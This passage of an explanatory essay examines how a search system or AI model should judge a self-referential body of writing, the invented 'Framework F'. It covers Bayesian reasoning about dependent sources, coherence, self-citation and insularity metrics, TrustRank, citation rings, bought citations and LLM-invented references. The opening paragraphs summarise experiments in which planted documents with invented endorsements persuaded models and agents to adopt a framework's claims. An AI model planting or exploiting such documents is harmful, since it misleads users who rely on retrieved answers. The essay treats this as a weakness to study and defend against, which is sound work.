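Several of these results should apply to Framework F. A single paper can shape an answer, so giving the model fewer of the 40 documents would not solve the problem. The paper format probably makes models more likely to accept the framework's claims, and an obscure publisher offers only partial protection against this on some systems. When a user asks about a term the framework coined, the model also has no source that contradicts the framework, and models in the SMeL Test did worst under that condition.

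These adoption rates may not carry over to self-referential frameworks. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment could find genuine material on each question, whereas a search for a coined term may return nothing else, which would raise adoption. But some of the planted documents contained invented endorsements, such as a favourable review in *Nature Catalysis*. An honest author with no outside support would not make such claims, so their papers might be less persuasive.

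None of these studies tested more than five planted documents at once, or a set of papers that openly shared one author and cited one another. A model might notice the shared name and treat the papers as a single source, although the effect of repeating one social media user's table gives some reason to doubt that it would.

The effect of coined vocabulary is also untested. Pradhan and Goley found that statistical jargon unsuited to the problem gave a source almost no extra influence. But that jargon came from real methods, so a model could detect that it was out of place by comparing it with established use, which an invented term lacks.

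## Why coherence and repetition are weak evidence

Agreement among several documents supports a claim only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. The 40 documents of the invented Framework F would probably have agreed either way, because one person wrote them all.

### Ten reports and one author

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a person's confidence in a claim. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

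odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. A report supporting it is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 3). One such report raises the odds to 3 to 999, a probability of about 0.3%.

Ten weak reports like this can make a very unlikely claim nearly certain if different investigators produce them independently, because the ratios multiply. Ten factors of 3 make 59,049, which brings the odds to about 59 to 1 and the probability to 98%.

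But suppose a single author wrote all ten reports and, having written the first, would have written the other nine whether or not the claim was true. Each of those nine then has a ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 0.3%. If the author would also have written the first report either way, it too has a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 0.1%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the reports are conditionally independent. For two reports, E₁ and E₂, about a claim H, this means:

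P(E₂ | E₁, H) = P(E₂ | H)

P(E₂ | E₁, not H) = P(E₂ | not H)

Two reports are independent if, for someone who already knew whether the claim was true, seeing the first would not change how likely the second was. Independent reports can still agree often. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who each answer correctly five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time. Their agreement is good evidence because the truth leads them both to the same answer.

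### Followers who repeat a leader

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, uses the same mathematics to ask how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. Counting heads seems sensible, but he imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If X is the guru and Y a follower, the likelihood ratio for their shared belief in H is a product of two fractions:

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, not H)]

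A blind follower always agrees with the guru, so both probabilities in the second fraction are 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. A follower who adopts only 80% of the guru's beliefs also adds none, provided the rate is the same for true and false beliefs. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

Blind followers are exactly as reliable as their guru because they hold the same beliefs, but their agreement adds no evidence. A system that scores each document's reliability separately and then adds up the scores would therefore overcount the followers. Goldman finds this fault in a 1981 model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner. The model gives some weight to anyone whose opinion is better than chance, so each additional follower pulls the total further toward the guru's view.

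A follower's opinion counts only if the follower is more likely to share the leader's belief when it is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The follower may reach the belief independently, for example by running another experiment. Or the follower may listen to the leader's reasons, look for objections the leader never considered, and agree only after finding that those objections fail.

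A layperson often doesn't know how an expert came to a belief. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may presume experts' beliefs are independent when they have no evidence against it. Even under that generous rule, a search system could not treat Framework F's 40 documents as independent, because the same name appears on all of them.

### Can dependent agreement still count?

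Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle that wholly dependent opinions add no evidence, and gives a qualified defence of going by how many people hold a view. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his reasoning with the example of a weather forecaster. People who repeat the forecast may know little about meteorology but still be good judges of meteorologists. If they trust this forecaster because of a long record of accurate forecasts, their trust is evidence that the forecast is right.

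Jennifer Lackey made a related argument in 2013, which Barnett explains using students in a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, while Beth and Chad give the opposite one, but Chad got his from Beth. For Lackey, whether Chad's agreement adds support depends on whether he used his own judgement. If he checked Beth's answer, or at least considered whether she was good at logic, his agreement adds some. If he simply repeated her answer, it adds none. Lackey's reason is that he isn't forming his belief rationally, so we don't need a general rule about dependence to explain why his agreement adds nothing.

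Barnett replies that such a rule is still necessary, because careful people's judgments can also be dependent. Suppose that millions of people determine the sex of chickens by the same method, which is right 90% of the time, and that none of them ever misapplies it. They may all be perfectly rational and have learned the method separately. But once one of them has called a chicken male, the others will all say the same, so the probability that it is male remains 90%.

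Barnett holds that an opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the earlier opinions could have predicted it with certainty. This explains most of Lackey's examples too. When Chad might have found a mistake, his agreement was not certain in advance, so it adds information. How much it adds depends on how good he is at finding mistakes. The table assumes that the question has two possible answers and that Beth gets it right five times in six.

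| How Chad reached the same answer as Beth | Probability that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| He copied it blindly | 83% |
| He copied it, but would have caught half of her mistakes | 91% |
| He worked alone and is as reliable as Beth | 96% |

Coady and Lackey are therefore right that some dependent agreement counts as evidence, although in this example it counts for less than independent work. It also counts only for what the second person checked. Readers who already know that Chad judged Beth to be good at logic have some evidence in her favour, but they learn nothing more from his copying her answer.

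Unpredictability alone does not make a source independent. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, and writes the opposite if he does. His answers are right more often than not, and nobody can predict them with certainty, but someone who already knows Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six. In the same way, a blog post that paraphrases Framework F with a few random errors is not a second source. Software that detects copied claims might miss it because the wording has changed.

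The chicken example also shows that a different author isn't always enough for independence. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes two senses of independence: deciding autonomously and having different perspectives. Suppose three adherents of Framework F each calculate the strength of "sorvic drag", its invented central process, using the author's formula. Even if they have never spoken to one another, all three will get the same wrong number if the formula is wrong.

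### Why a coherent system can be false

The documents in a large framework repeat and build on one another. One may define a quantity that a second uses to explain a puzzle, while a third resolves a difficulty in the second. A reader may find this more persuasive than repetition because each document seems to support the others in a different way.

Some philosophers have defended a general version of this idea called coherentism, the view that a belief is justified when it coheres with a person's other beliefs. Olsson's survey *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003, revised 2025) presents two traditional objections. The isolation objection is that coherence concerns only how the parts of a system relate to one another, so it is unclear why it should be a guide to the world outside that system. The alternative systems objection is that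 many incompatible systems can be equally coherent.

Another author could write 40 documents that fit together just as well, but in which sorvic drag speeds objects up instead of slowing them down. At most one of the two systems is true. If there were 20 such rivals, and coherence were the only evidence for any of them, none would warrant a probability above 5%.

Most influential coherentists respond by giving special weight to beliefs that are close to experience, such as observations. This reconnects justification to the outside world, but it also means that justification no longer depends on coherence alone.

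A model with witnesses makes it possible to calculate how much work coherence does. In 1946, C. I. Lewis argued that even rather unreliable witnesses can establish a story if they tell it independently, because there are so many false stories that they would hardly ever choose the same one by chance. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten suspects, one of whom, Smith, has an initial probability of guilt of 0.1. Suppose that each witness names the real criminal with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the other nine suspects at random. The likelihood ratio when a witness names Smith is:

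LR = r / [(1 − r) / 9] = 9r / (1 − r)

If r is 0.4, each witness is wrong more often than right, but the ratio is 6. If r is 0.1, each witness is only guessing, and the ratio is 1. The table gives the probability that Smith is guilty.

| Witnesses who name Smith | Independent, r = 0.4 | Independent guesses, r = 0.1 | First witness has r = 0.4, others copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 40% |
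| 2 | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 96% | 10% | 40% |

The statements in each row agree perfectly, so they are equally coherent in all three columns. Agreement makes the statements more likely to be true only when the witnesses are independent and each has some credibility on their own.

The philosopher Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that independence was enough, even for witnesses with no credibility of their own. Michael Huemer argued against this in 1997, and Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. The proof is short in terms of likelihood ratios. A report that has no effect by itself has a ratio of 1, and the ratios of conditionally independent reports multiply, so any number of such reports has a combined ratio of 1.

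Huemer later changed his mind and argued that the proof uses the wrong definitions of independence and lack of credibility. Under his definitions, agreement between individually useless witnesses can raise the probability of what they say. Olsson replies that conditional independence is the standard definition and has proved very useful elsewhere, including in computer science. Neither argument would help Framework F, because its 40 documents are not independent in any ordinary sense.

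Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that, even when witnesses are independent and credible, no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of statements is more likely to be true, everything else being equal. They found pairs of three-statement sets in which one set is more probable when the witnesses' reliability is low and the other is more probable when it is high. A measure that ranks the sets by their content alone must therefore rank them wrongly at one of those levels of reliability.

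Olsson reached a similar conclusion in 2005 using a case with just two witnesses who say the same thing. These theorems rule out a universal guarantee, but coherence may still be a useful rule of thumb. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, higher coherence usually came with higher probability under almost every established measure. But the simulations don't make coherence a substitute for independence.

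Adding explanations can also make a system more coherent without making it more likely to be true. In Olsson's example, Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety can't fly. The two statements fit together poorly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin. All three statements now cohere, but there is one more claim that could be false. Once we take into account that each statement was reported, the larger set can be more likely to be true, because Rick's report may make the other two more believable. If Jane had made all three reports, though, she might have thought of the penguin only because someone asked her why Tweety couldn't fly.

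### How a framework absorbs objections

An author can do the same with every difficulty that arises. Boudry (2011) analyses this in a chapter of *Here be Dragons* that is based on a paper with Johan Braeckman. An *immunising strategy* is an argument that defenders bring in from outside to protect a theory from criticism or contrary evidence. An *epistemic defence mechanism* has the same effect but is part of the theory's structure. The two can be hard to tell apart, because a defence that starts as an excuse may later become part of the theory.

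One method is to change what a claim means after finding evidence it has difficulty explaining. One of Boudry's examples is Sigmund Freud's claim that repressed libido causes all neuroses. Freud originally meant sexual desire, but this made the neuroses of soldiers in the First World War difficult to explain. He could keep the universal claim only by widening "libido" to include a general kind of self-love. Coined terms make such changes easier because nobody outside the framework has a settled definition to compare with the new one.

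Another method is to infer a hidden cause only after seeing the result. The magician James Randi described a water diviner who left his failures out of his success rate, saying his powers were not working at those times. A correct answer was the only sign that his powers were working, so no results could have counted against him.

Conspiracy theorists' circular reasoning goes further because it counts contrary evidence as support. Framework F would do the same if it treated every journal rejection as proof that the field feared the theory.

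Probability theory does not allow both acceptance and rejection to support a claim. If R stands for rejection, the probability of a theory T before anyone knows the outcome is an average of its probabilities after each outcome:

P(T) = P(T | R) × P(R) + P(T | not R) × P(not R)

If a rejection would raise the probability of the theory, an acceptance must lower it. An author who counts rejections as confirmation must therefore count an acceptance as evidence against the theory. If journals would reject the paper 95% of the time whether the theory was true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a rejection is not evidence for or against it.

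Suppose Framework F predicts that sorvic drag will slow a spinning disc, but its author runs a test and sees no slowing. If this result had a 5% chance of occurring if the theory were true and a 95% chance if it were false, the likelihood ratio is 1 to 19, which is strong evidence against the theory. The author then writes a new document saying that nearby instruments suppress the effect. The revised theory fits the result, but it would also have fitted a disc that slowed down. The documents are now more coherent, but future tests of this kind can support the theory much less.

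Scientists also protect their theories with additional assumptions, and Boudry accepts that there is often no clear point at which this becomes pseudoscience. Following Imre Lakatos, he looks for assumptions whose only effect is to prevent refutation. Finding one in a single document from a collection of 40 would prove little. But if every difficulty were explained away like this, the collection would contain no failures, however poor the theory was.

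### What coherence can earn

If two of a framework's documents contradict each other, they cannot both be true, whoever wrote them. The framework as a whole is then false, though some of its individual claims may still be true. Finding no contradiction supports the framework much less strongly than finding one counts against it, especially if the system has read only a few of the documents.

Some contradictions appear only when a reader puts three statements together. Olsson gives the example of Jane being taller than Martha, Martha taller than Karen, and Karen taller than Jane. Any two of these statements are compatible. If each statement were in a different one of Framework F's 40 documents, a search that returned five documents at random would include all three about 0.1% of the time. It would include both of two directly contradictory documents about 1.3% of the time.

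Coherence can also provide real support for a theory when it fits facts that other people have established. This holds even if the theorist works alone, because the facts were established independently. Boudry imagines that many species carry passages in Hebrew that together make up most of the Old Testament. The single hypothesis that a designer wanted to write out that text would explain all the passages and predict that undiscovered species carry the missing verses. A hypothesis that gives the designer a separate intention for each species would explain nothing beyond the facts it started with.

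In a mathematical theory, these separate intentions correspond to free parameters, numbers the author can adjust to fit the data. Suppose a theory matches eight independently established measurements, and a false theory would have a 1 in 10 chance of matching each. If a true theory would match them all and the theory has no free parameters, the likelihood ratio is 10⁸, or 100 million. If the author adjusted three parameters to fit three of the measurements, only the other five matches count, and the ratio falls to 100,000. With eight free parameters, the author could have matched all eight measurements even if the theory were false, so the ratio is 1.

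A formula with few free parameters can still mislead, because a paper usually presents only the formula that worked. An author who tried 100,000 unrelated formulas could expect about one to match five such measurements by luck. New predictions avoid this problem because the author must choose the formula before the result is available.

### The calculation for F and G

Suppose that two invented frameworks, F and G, each start with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and that the first document for each has a likelihood ratio of 3. A search system that received five documents by F's author and treated them as independent would give F a probability of about 20%. If it treated all 40 as independent, it would arrive at odds of about 12 quadrillion to 1 in favor of F.

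The later documents could be weak evidence for F, because an author who found a fatal mistake might stop writing. If the author would have continued 95% of the time with a sound theory and 90% of the time with an unsound one, the 39 later documents together have a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, and the probability of F remains about 0.3%. The outside paper that mentions F in passing doesn't change this, because its author would have been about as likely to mention a false theory as a true one.

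Framework G has the same 40 documents, but the outside paper reports that a laboratory confirmed a surprising prediction. If the laboratory had an 80% chance of getting this result if G is true and a 4% chance if G is false, the likelihood ratio is 20, and the probability of G rises from 0.3% to about 6%. G is still probably wrong on these assumptions, but the one outside paper raises its probability far more than the author's last 39 documents did. Wikipedia requires independent sources for the same reason.

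A second laboratory with the same result would raise the probability of G to about 55%, and a third to 96%, if all three worked independently. But if they all used an instrument that G's author had calibrated, one faulty calibration could have produced all three results. If the starting probability were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the first laboratory alone would bring G to about 38%.

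## What citation patterns reveal

When outsiders test a theory, their paper normally cites it, as the laboratory's paper cites the invented Framework G. A search system can therefore learn something about a group of documents from who cites them and whom they cite, before it evaluates their content.

### Two measures of self-reference

The self-citation share is the fraction of a body of work's references that point to its own author's documents. In the invented Framework F, 480 of the 600 references do:

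self-citation share = 480 / 600 = 80%

Insularity concerns incoming citations. It is the degree to which citations to a group of documents come from inside the group. F's documents have received 481 citations, and only one comes from outside:

insularity = 480 / 481 = 99.8%

A system can estimate the self-citation share from a few documents, because the reference lists are part of the text. Five of F's documents would contain about 75 references, about 60 of them to the author's own work. Insularity is harder to measure, because it requires an index of everyone else's papers, but harder to disguise. If F's author had signed half of the documents with a pen name, only about half of the 480 internal references would look like self-citations. The apparent self-citation share would fall to about 40%, but the insularity of the 40 documents as a group would stay the same.

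Neither number proves that anything is wrong. Insularity depends heavily on how much an author writes. An author's three documents, each citing all the earlier ones, contain three internal citations, so one outside citation gives an insularity of 75%. F also has one outside citation, but its insularity is 99.8%. If ten outside papers had cited F, its insularity would still be 98%. The number of independent authors who cite the work is more informative than the percentage.

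Small fields also look insular. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* maps research on whether swimming pools contribute to childhood asthma. Five of the six most cited researchers worked in the group that started this line of research, so later papers could hardly avoid citing it. The effect is more extreme in the first papers on any new theory, because their author has nobody else to cite on the subject.

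### How much self-citation is normal

*A standardized citation metrics author database annotated for scientific field* (Ioannidis, Baas and colleagues, 2019) gives self-citation figures for the 100,000 most cited scientists. It counts a citation as a self-citation if the citing and cited papers share any author, and it reports self-citations as a percentage of citations received. These figures are therefore comparable with F's insularity of 99.8%, not with F's self-citation share of 80%.

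The median scientist in the database received 12.7% of citations from their own or their co-authors' papers, and half of the scientists fell between 8.6% and 17.7%. Only 1,085 exceeded 40%, and the highest figure was 93.8%. F's rate is higher than any of these, but the comparison is unfair in one respect, because scientists enter this database when many other people cite them. An unknown author whose only citation comes from their own second paper has a rate of 100%.

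The normal rate of self-citation also depends on the field. *Quantitative research assessment* (Ioannidis and Maniadis, 2023) lists the rates that only 5% and 1% of highly cited authors exceed.

| Field | Top 5% exceed | Top 1% exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and astronomy | 40.6% | 52.7% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 37.7% | 56.0% |
| Chemistry | 32.2% | 45.6% |
| Clinical medicine | 22.1% | 29.3% |
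| Economics and business | 16.6% | 24.2% |
| All fields | 29.4% | 42.4% |

A self-citation rate of 35% would be unremarkable for a physicist but extreme for an economist. Scientists who started publishing recently can also have a median rate three times that of very senior ones. Ioannidis and Maniadis add that many self-citations are entirely appropriate, and that leaving them out can make old work look new.

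*Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers* measures outgoing references the same way as the self-citation share. It includes only authors with at least nine papers as first or last author and at least 100 references across those papers, so one short paper can't produce an extreme score. F is well above both minimums.

Ioannidis and colleagues advise against using any citation metrics for authors with very high self-citation rates. They argue that subtracting the self-citations may not be enough, because extreme rates can accompany other distortions, so someone has to examine each case. A search system therefore shouldn't treat F's 481 citations as evidence that a field has accepted it or that its claims are false. The system still has to find the one outside paper and read it.

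The same database lists each scientist's ratio of citations to citing papers. F's 481 citations come from 41 documents, a ratio of about 12, whereas only 5,709 of the 100,000 scientists have a ratio above 2. A system should not count F's high ratio as a separate warning, because it comes from the same 480 references as the other two figures.

### Finding citation rings

Authors or journals can also agree to cite one another, and subtracting self-citations does not reveal this. According to Ioannidis and Maniadis, each citing author usually supplies a very small share of a scientist's citations, while in a citation ring a handful of authors may supply more than 50% or even 80%. A small specialty can show the same concentration without any agreement.

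Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, designed an algorithm called CIDRE to separate the two cases for journals. It compares the citations from one journal to another with the number to expect given their fields and sizes. If journal i belongs to field A and journal j to field B, the expected number is:

λ = (i's share of A's outgoing citations) × (j's share of B's incoming citations) × (citations from A to B)

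Suppose journals in field A cite journals in field B 10,000 times, journal i makes 2% of A's outgoing citations, and journal j receives 1% of B's incoming ones. The expected number of citations from i to j is 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2. If i cites j 40 times, CIDRE flags the citations as excessive. It uses a statistical test that allows for the large number of journal pairs, and it counts only citations to papers from the previous two years, because those determine a journal's impact factor.

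CIDRE then identifies groups of journals. A journal's donor score is the fraction of its outgoing citations that are excessive and go to other members of the group, and its recipient score is the corresponding fraction of incoming citations. The algorithm starts with every journal, removes those with both scores below 0.15, recalculates the scores, and repeats until no more journals drop out. It flags each remaining connected group whose members have exchanged more than 50 citations.

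CIDRE flagged 184 groups in a network of 48,821 journals between 2010 and 2019, averaging four journals each. The publisher of Journal Citation Reports, an annual journal ranking, had suspended 22 groups for excessive citations between journals. CIDRE found 12 of them, 10 of those before the publisher did. Three standard methods for finding clusters in networks matched none of the 22. Some of CIDRE's misses came from gaps in the data. It missed one group because the database left out two retracted papers, and found the group once the researchers restored them.

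But most of the flagged groups had never been suspended, and some had innocent explanations. One was a group of crystallography journals in which 594 citations went to a single paper about widely used software. Two of the journals required users of the software to cite that paper. Another arose from a literary journal's annual bibliography, a 42-page article with a 40-page reference list. Kojaku and colleagues say CIDRE should support expert judgement and not make decisions automatically.

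CIDRE would probably miss Framework F. If each author is a point in the network, F's only author is a single point, and the algorithm ignores citations from a point to itself. If each document is a point, a typical pair has at most one citation between them. CIDRE never sets the expected number of citations below 1, so a single citation cannot count as excessive. The method is better suited to detecting a group of adherents who cite one another heavily than to detecting a lone author.

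### Trust that spreads from vetted pages

Another approach asks whether a chain of links leads back to something that people have checked. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, developed it for web pages, but the same calculation works for citations. Experts first choose a set of good pages, called seeds. Each seed divides its trust equally among the pages it links to, and those pages pass on their trust in the same way. The score of a page p is:

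trust(p) = 0.85 × Σ [trust(q) / number of links on q] + 0.15 × seed(p)

The sum covers every page q that links to p, and seed(p) is zero unless p is a seed. The damping factor of 0.85 reduces trust at each step, because pages further from the seeds are less certain to be good.

The team tested TrustRank on 31 million websites with 178 seeds, selected from 1,250 sites that one of the researchers had examined. They divided the sites into 20 groups by score and found almost no spam in a sample from the top five groups. Under PageRank, an older method that starts every page with some score, nearly 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest group were spam.

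For Framework F, suppose that the outside paper has trust t and 50 references, one of which is to F. If F's documents all have the same mix of references, 80% of the trust they pass on stays within F. The total trust of the 40 documents, S, then satisfies:

S = 0.85 × (0.8S + t/50)

0.32S = 0.017t

S ≈ 0.053t

That is about 0.0013t for each document. Without any self-citations, S would be 0.017t, so F's internal references roughly triple its trust. But if the outside paper had no trust to pass on, S would be zero however many documents the author added.

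TrustRank has two weaknesses that matter here. It gives a score of zero to any non-seed site with no incoming links, and more than 13 million of the 31 million sites had none. Sound new work that nobody has cited yet would get the same score as spam. A bad page can also benefit from one careless link. In a seven-page example from Gyöngyi and colleagues, a bad page with a link from a good one scores 0.13, slightly more than a good page with 0.12.

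### What the outside citation is for

Framework G has the same citation figures as F, so it also gets 0.053t if the paper citing it has the same trust and number of references as the one citing F. A paper that refuted F would also give it 0.053t, because the calculation counts a citation regardless of its purpose.

*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* points out that citations can range from attribution to critique to dismissal. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* offers a machine-readable vocabulary for recording citations and their types. If a paper has no such labels, a system has to read the sentences around each citation and decide whether they support the cited work, criticise it or merely mention it.

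Those sentences would distinguish the passing mention of F from the laboratory's test of G. An endorsement of a framework isn't enough if the citing paper has no evidence of its own, for the same reason that dependent reports add little.

### How citation built authority in medicine

Claims can also gain unsupported authority in mainstream research. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the belief that β-amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, is produced in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He found 242 papers that discussed this belief and classified the 675 citations among them. Of these citations, 636 were supportive, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical.

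Only ten of the compared papers contained primary data on the question. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the belief and received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers. The other six, whose data weakened or refuted the belief, received 6%. Three of these six came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients, 28 of whom had no affected muscle fibres. Two others came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers, so the neglect seems to have depended on the papers' findings rather than on who wrote them.

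Greenberg describes three other distortions. One is *amplification*, in which papers without data increase the apparent support for a claim. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, but the chains of supportive citations leading from one paper to another grew 777-fold, to 220,553. One review article was part of 63% of these chains.

*Diversion* changes the meaning of the cited work. One study did not find β-amyloid or its precursor protein in three of five patients and found it in only a few fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited the study as confirmation. *Invention* includes turning a hypothesis into a fact by citing it. Some papers stated that the protein accumulated before other abnormalities appeared, but the earlier papers they cited had only suggested this or had not discussed it.

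To see how much neglecting critical data mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which authors who made supportive statements also cited the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities. This shows that the missing citations could have produced the imbalance, but it doesn't settle whether the belief is true. Greenberg studied one belief, so his results also don't show how common such distortions are.

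Related work suggests that other fields have this problem too. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes 51 follow-up studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies cited one another extensively, but an article questioning whether the operation works received only two citations in the network. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* reports a milder bias in research on this plastics chemical, where papers finding harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers finding none.

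A system that counted papers or authors would probably mistake Greenberg's network for broad support. If it followed the citations back to papers with data, it would find four supportive papers, all from one laboratory, and six with evidence against the claim. Following F's citations would lead repeatedly to other documents by F's author, so this method could detect the weakness in both cases.

### Polywater and cold fusion

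Some discredited theories show little self-citation. In the 1960s and early 1970s, researchers studied polywater, a supposed new form of water. Ackermann's *Bibliometrics of a controversial scientific literature* found that author self-citation in this research was insignificant, so a filter based on self-citation would not have flagged it.

*Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature* (Ackermann, 2006) compared the number of publications, not citations, on polywater and cold fusion, the supposed fusion of atomic nuclei at room temperature. Polywater publications rose from 20 in 1968 to 132 in 1970, then fell to five in 1974. Cold fusion publications reached 320 in 1990, the year after the first announcement, and had dropped to 65 by 1994. About two-thirds of the publications on each topic appeared in journals covered by the Science Citation Index, a major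 journal database.

Four features distinguished both episodes from ordinary research: one or more influential first papers, a rapid rise and fall in the number of authors, work in several disciplines, and a rapid rise and fall in publications. These features would be of limited use to a search system during an episode, because the decline is visible only afterwards and successful fields can begin in a similar way. Ackermann cites earlier work on pulsars, whose literature also had influential first papers and grew rapidly. John and Fritsche (2013) looked for patterns that might distinguish cold fusion from research on fullerenes, a form of carbon whose discovery in 1985 led to a lasting research area.

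The most important difference from Framework F is that many researchers outside the original teams worked on polywater and cold fusion. Their work gave the scientific community a basis for rejecting the claims, so a search for polywater or cold fusion should return independent assessments.

### Bought citations

Outside citations can be fake. In *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers* (2025), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues examined about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles for signs of citation fraud. They then posed as a fictional author and bought 50 citations from a company that sells them. Their survey of faculty at highly ranked universities confirmed that Google Scholar is widely used to evaluate scientists, which gives people a reason to buy citations.

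Richardson (2025) describes another scheme on his blog. He joined a WhatsApp group for sellers of such services, where one offered to raise a buyer's h-index on Google Scholar. (An author has an h-index of 10 if ten of their papers have at least ten citations each.) He notes that a fictitious scientist called Ike Antkare had become one of the world's most highly cited scientists 15 years earlier, and that Google Scholar still appeared to have done nothing to curb manipulation.

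If F's author bought 50 citations, the number of outside citations would rise from 1 to 51, and insularity would fall from 99.8% to 90.4%. An honest author with no outside support would score worse than one who had paid for it. Low insularity should never count in a framework's favour unless the system has checked who the outside authors are and what they wrote.

TrustRank offers some protection, because citations bought from papers with no trust pass none on. How much it offers depends on the choice of seeds. If a whole preprint server were a seed, anyone who posted a paper there could pass on some of its trust. Gyöngyi and colleagues chose only seed sites where an identifiable authority, such as a university or company, controlled the content. A server that accepts papers from the public would probably fail that test, so a system would do better to choose individual papers as seeds.

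### Invented references

Language models are another source of false citations because they produce references to papers that do not exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Formatting errors and gaps in databases had always made some references impossible to match with a real title, so the researchers measured the increase in unmatched references over the rate before language models came into wide use. They estimate that papers in four collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

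| Collection | Invented references, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| SSRN (mainly social science and law preprints) | 1.91% |
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |

Studies of individual fields also show a recent increase in invented references. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three major computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, about half of them at the most recent event. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that verified cases at one computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

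These invented references probably seldom give an obscure theorist new outside citations. Zhao and colleagues found that when an invented reference names a real scientist, that person tends to be unusually productive and highly cited. The greater risk is in the framework's own reference lists. At the rate found in SSRN papers, about two of F's 120 references to other people's work would be invented. Papers by single authors and small teams also have higher rates of invented references than papers by larger teams.

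Looking up each cited title is a simple check, but it is becoming less dependable. Google Scholar sometimes creates an entry for a paper solely because other papers cite it, and Zhao's team found a growing number of such entries that match no real publication. A system should therefore try to open the cited paper rather than accept a catalogue entry as proof that it exists.

Authors, or their software, may also cite a real paper for a claim it does not make, as in Greenberg's examples of diversion. This problem is more common, and the title search cannot detect it, but a reader can check for it by opening the paper.

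### Gaps in the citation record

Citation databases cover journals much better than blogs and repositories, where an author like F's is likely to publish. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for the Ioannidis database explain that its data come from Scopus, a selective index, and that Google Scholar usually counts more citations because it accepts many more kinds of source. Choosing between Scopus and Google Scholar is therefore a tradeoff between missing documents and including unreliable ones.

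For F, the gaps could reverse the result. An index that covered the outside paper but none of the author's 40 documents would record only the outside citation, giving an insularity of 0%. An index that covered the 40 documents but not the outside paper would give 100%. For G, that second index would omit the laboratory's measurement.

Errors in identifying authors can have similar effects. Ioannidis and colleagues checked 500 author records and found that 13 of the authors had their work split between two records. Such a split would make some self-citations look like outside support. Merging two people with the same name would make citations between them look like self-citations.

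A system can reduce these problems by extracting references from the documents it retrieves and searching several indexes for papers that cite those documents. If few of the documents appear in any index, the system should record their insularity as unknown.

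## What the place of publication reveals

A document usually carries the name of a journal or repository, even when no citation index covers it. A search system can look up what checks that outlet makes before publishing. These range from months of expert review to almost nothing, and some journals misrepresent theirs.

### What makes a journal predatory

*Predatory journals* (Grudniewicz, Moher and Cobey, 2019) describes a woman with breast cancer who had exhausted the standard treatments. Her alternative-medicine practitioner gave her an article about vitamin infusions, and both thought it offered hope. Then her son-in-law noticed that it came from a predatory journal, so probably nobody had vetted the claim.

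He and 42 other people from ten countries later met in Ottawa and agreed to define predatory journals and publishers as those that "prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship". The signs are false or misleading information, poor editorial practice, a lack of transparency, and aggressive, indiscriminate requests for papers. A journal does not have to show all four. False information includes made-up impact factors and misleading lists of editors.

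Careless peer review is often a prominent feature of these journals, but the group left out review quality because outsiders cannot assess it, since many legitimate journals also keep their reviewers' reports private. It left out intent to deceive for a similar reason.

Under this definition, the label "predatory" describes how the publisher behaves, while a reader mainly wants to know whether a competent person checked the paper. A journal can have an honest website and still review papers carelessly, and sound papers can appear in predatory journals. Grudniewicz and colleagues cite a study of 46,000 researchers in Italy, about 5% of whom had published in such outlets. Some researchers are duped, while others knowingly pay to add a publication to their CV.

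How openly a journal describes its peer review is easier to measure than how good the review is. Wicherts (2016), in *Peer Review Quality and Transparency of the Peer-Review Process*, developed a 14-item scale for rating this openness from a journal's website. When 231 authors rated the subscription journals that had published them, higher transparency was associated with better peer review but not with the journal's impact factor. This result does not support a system that treats a high impact factor as a sign of careful reviewing.

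### A flawed paper sent to 304 journals

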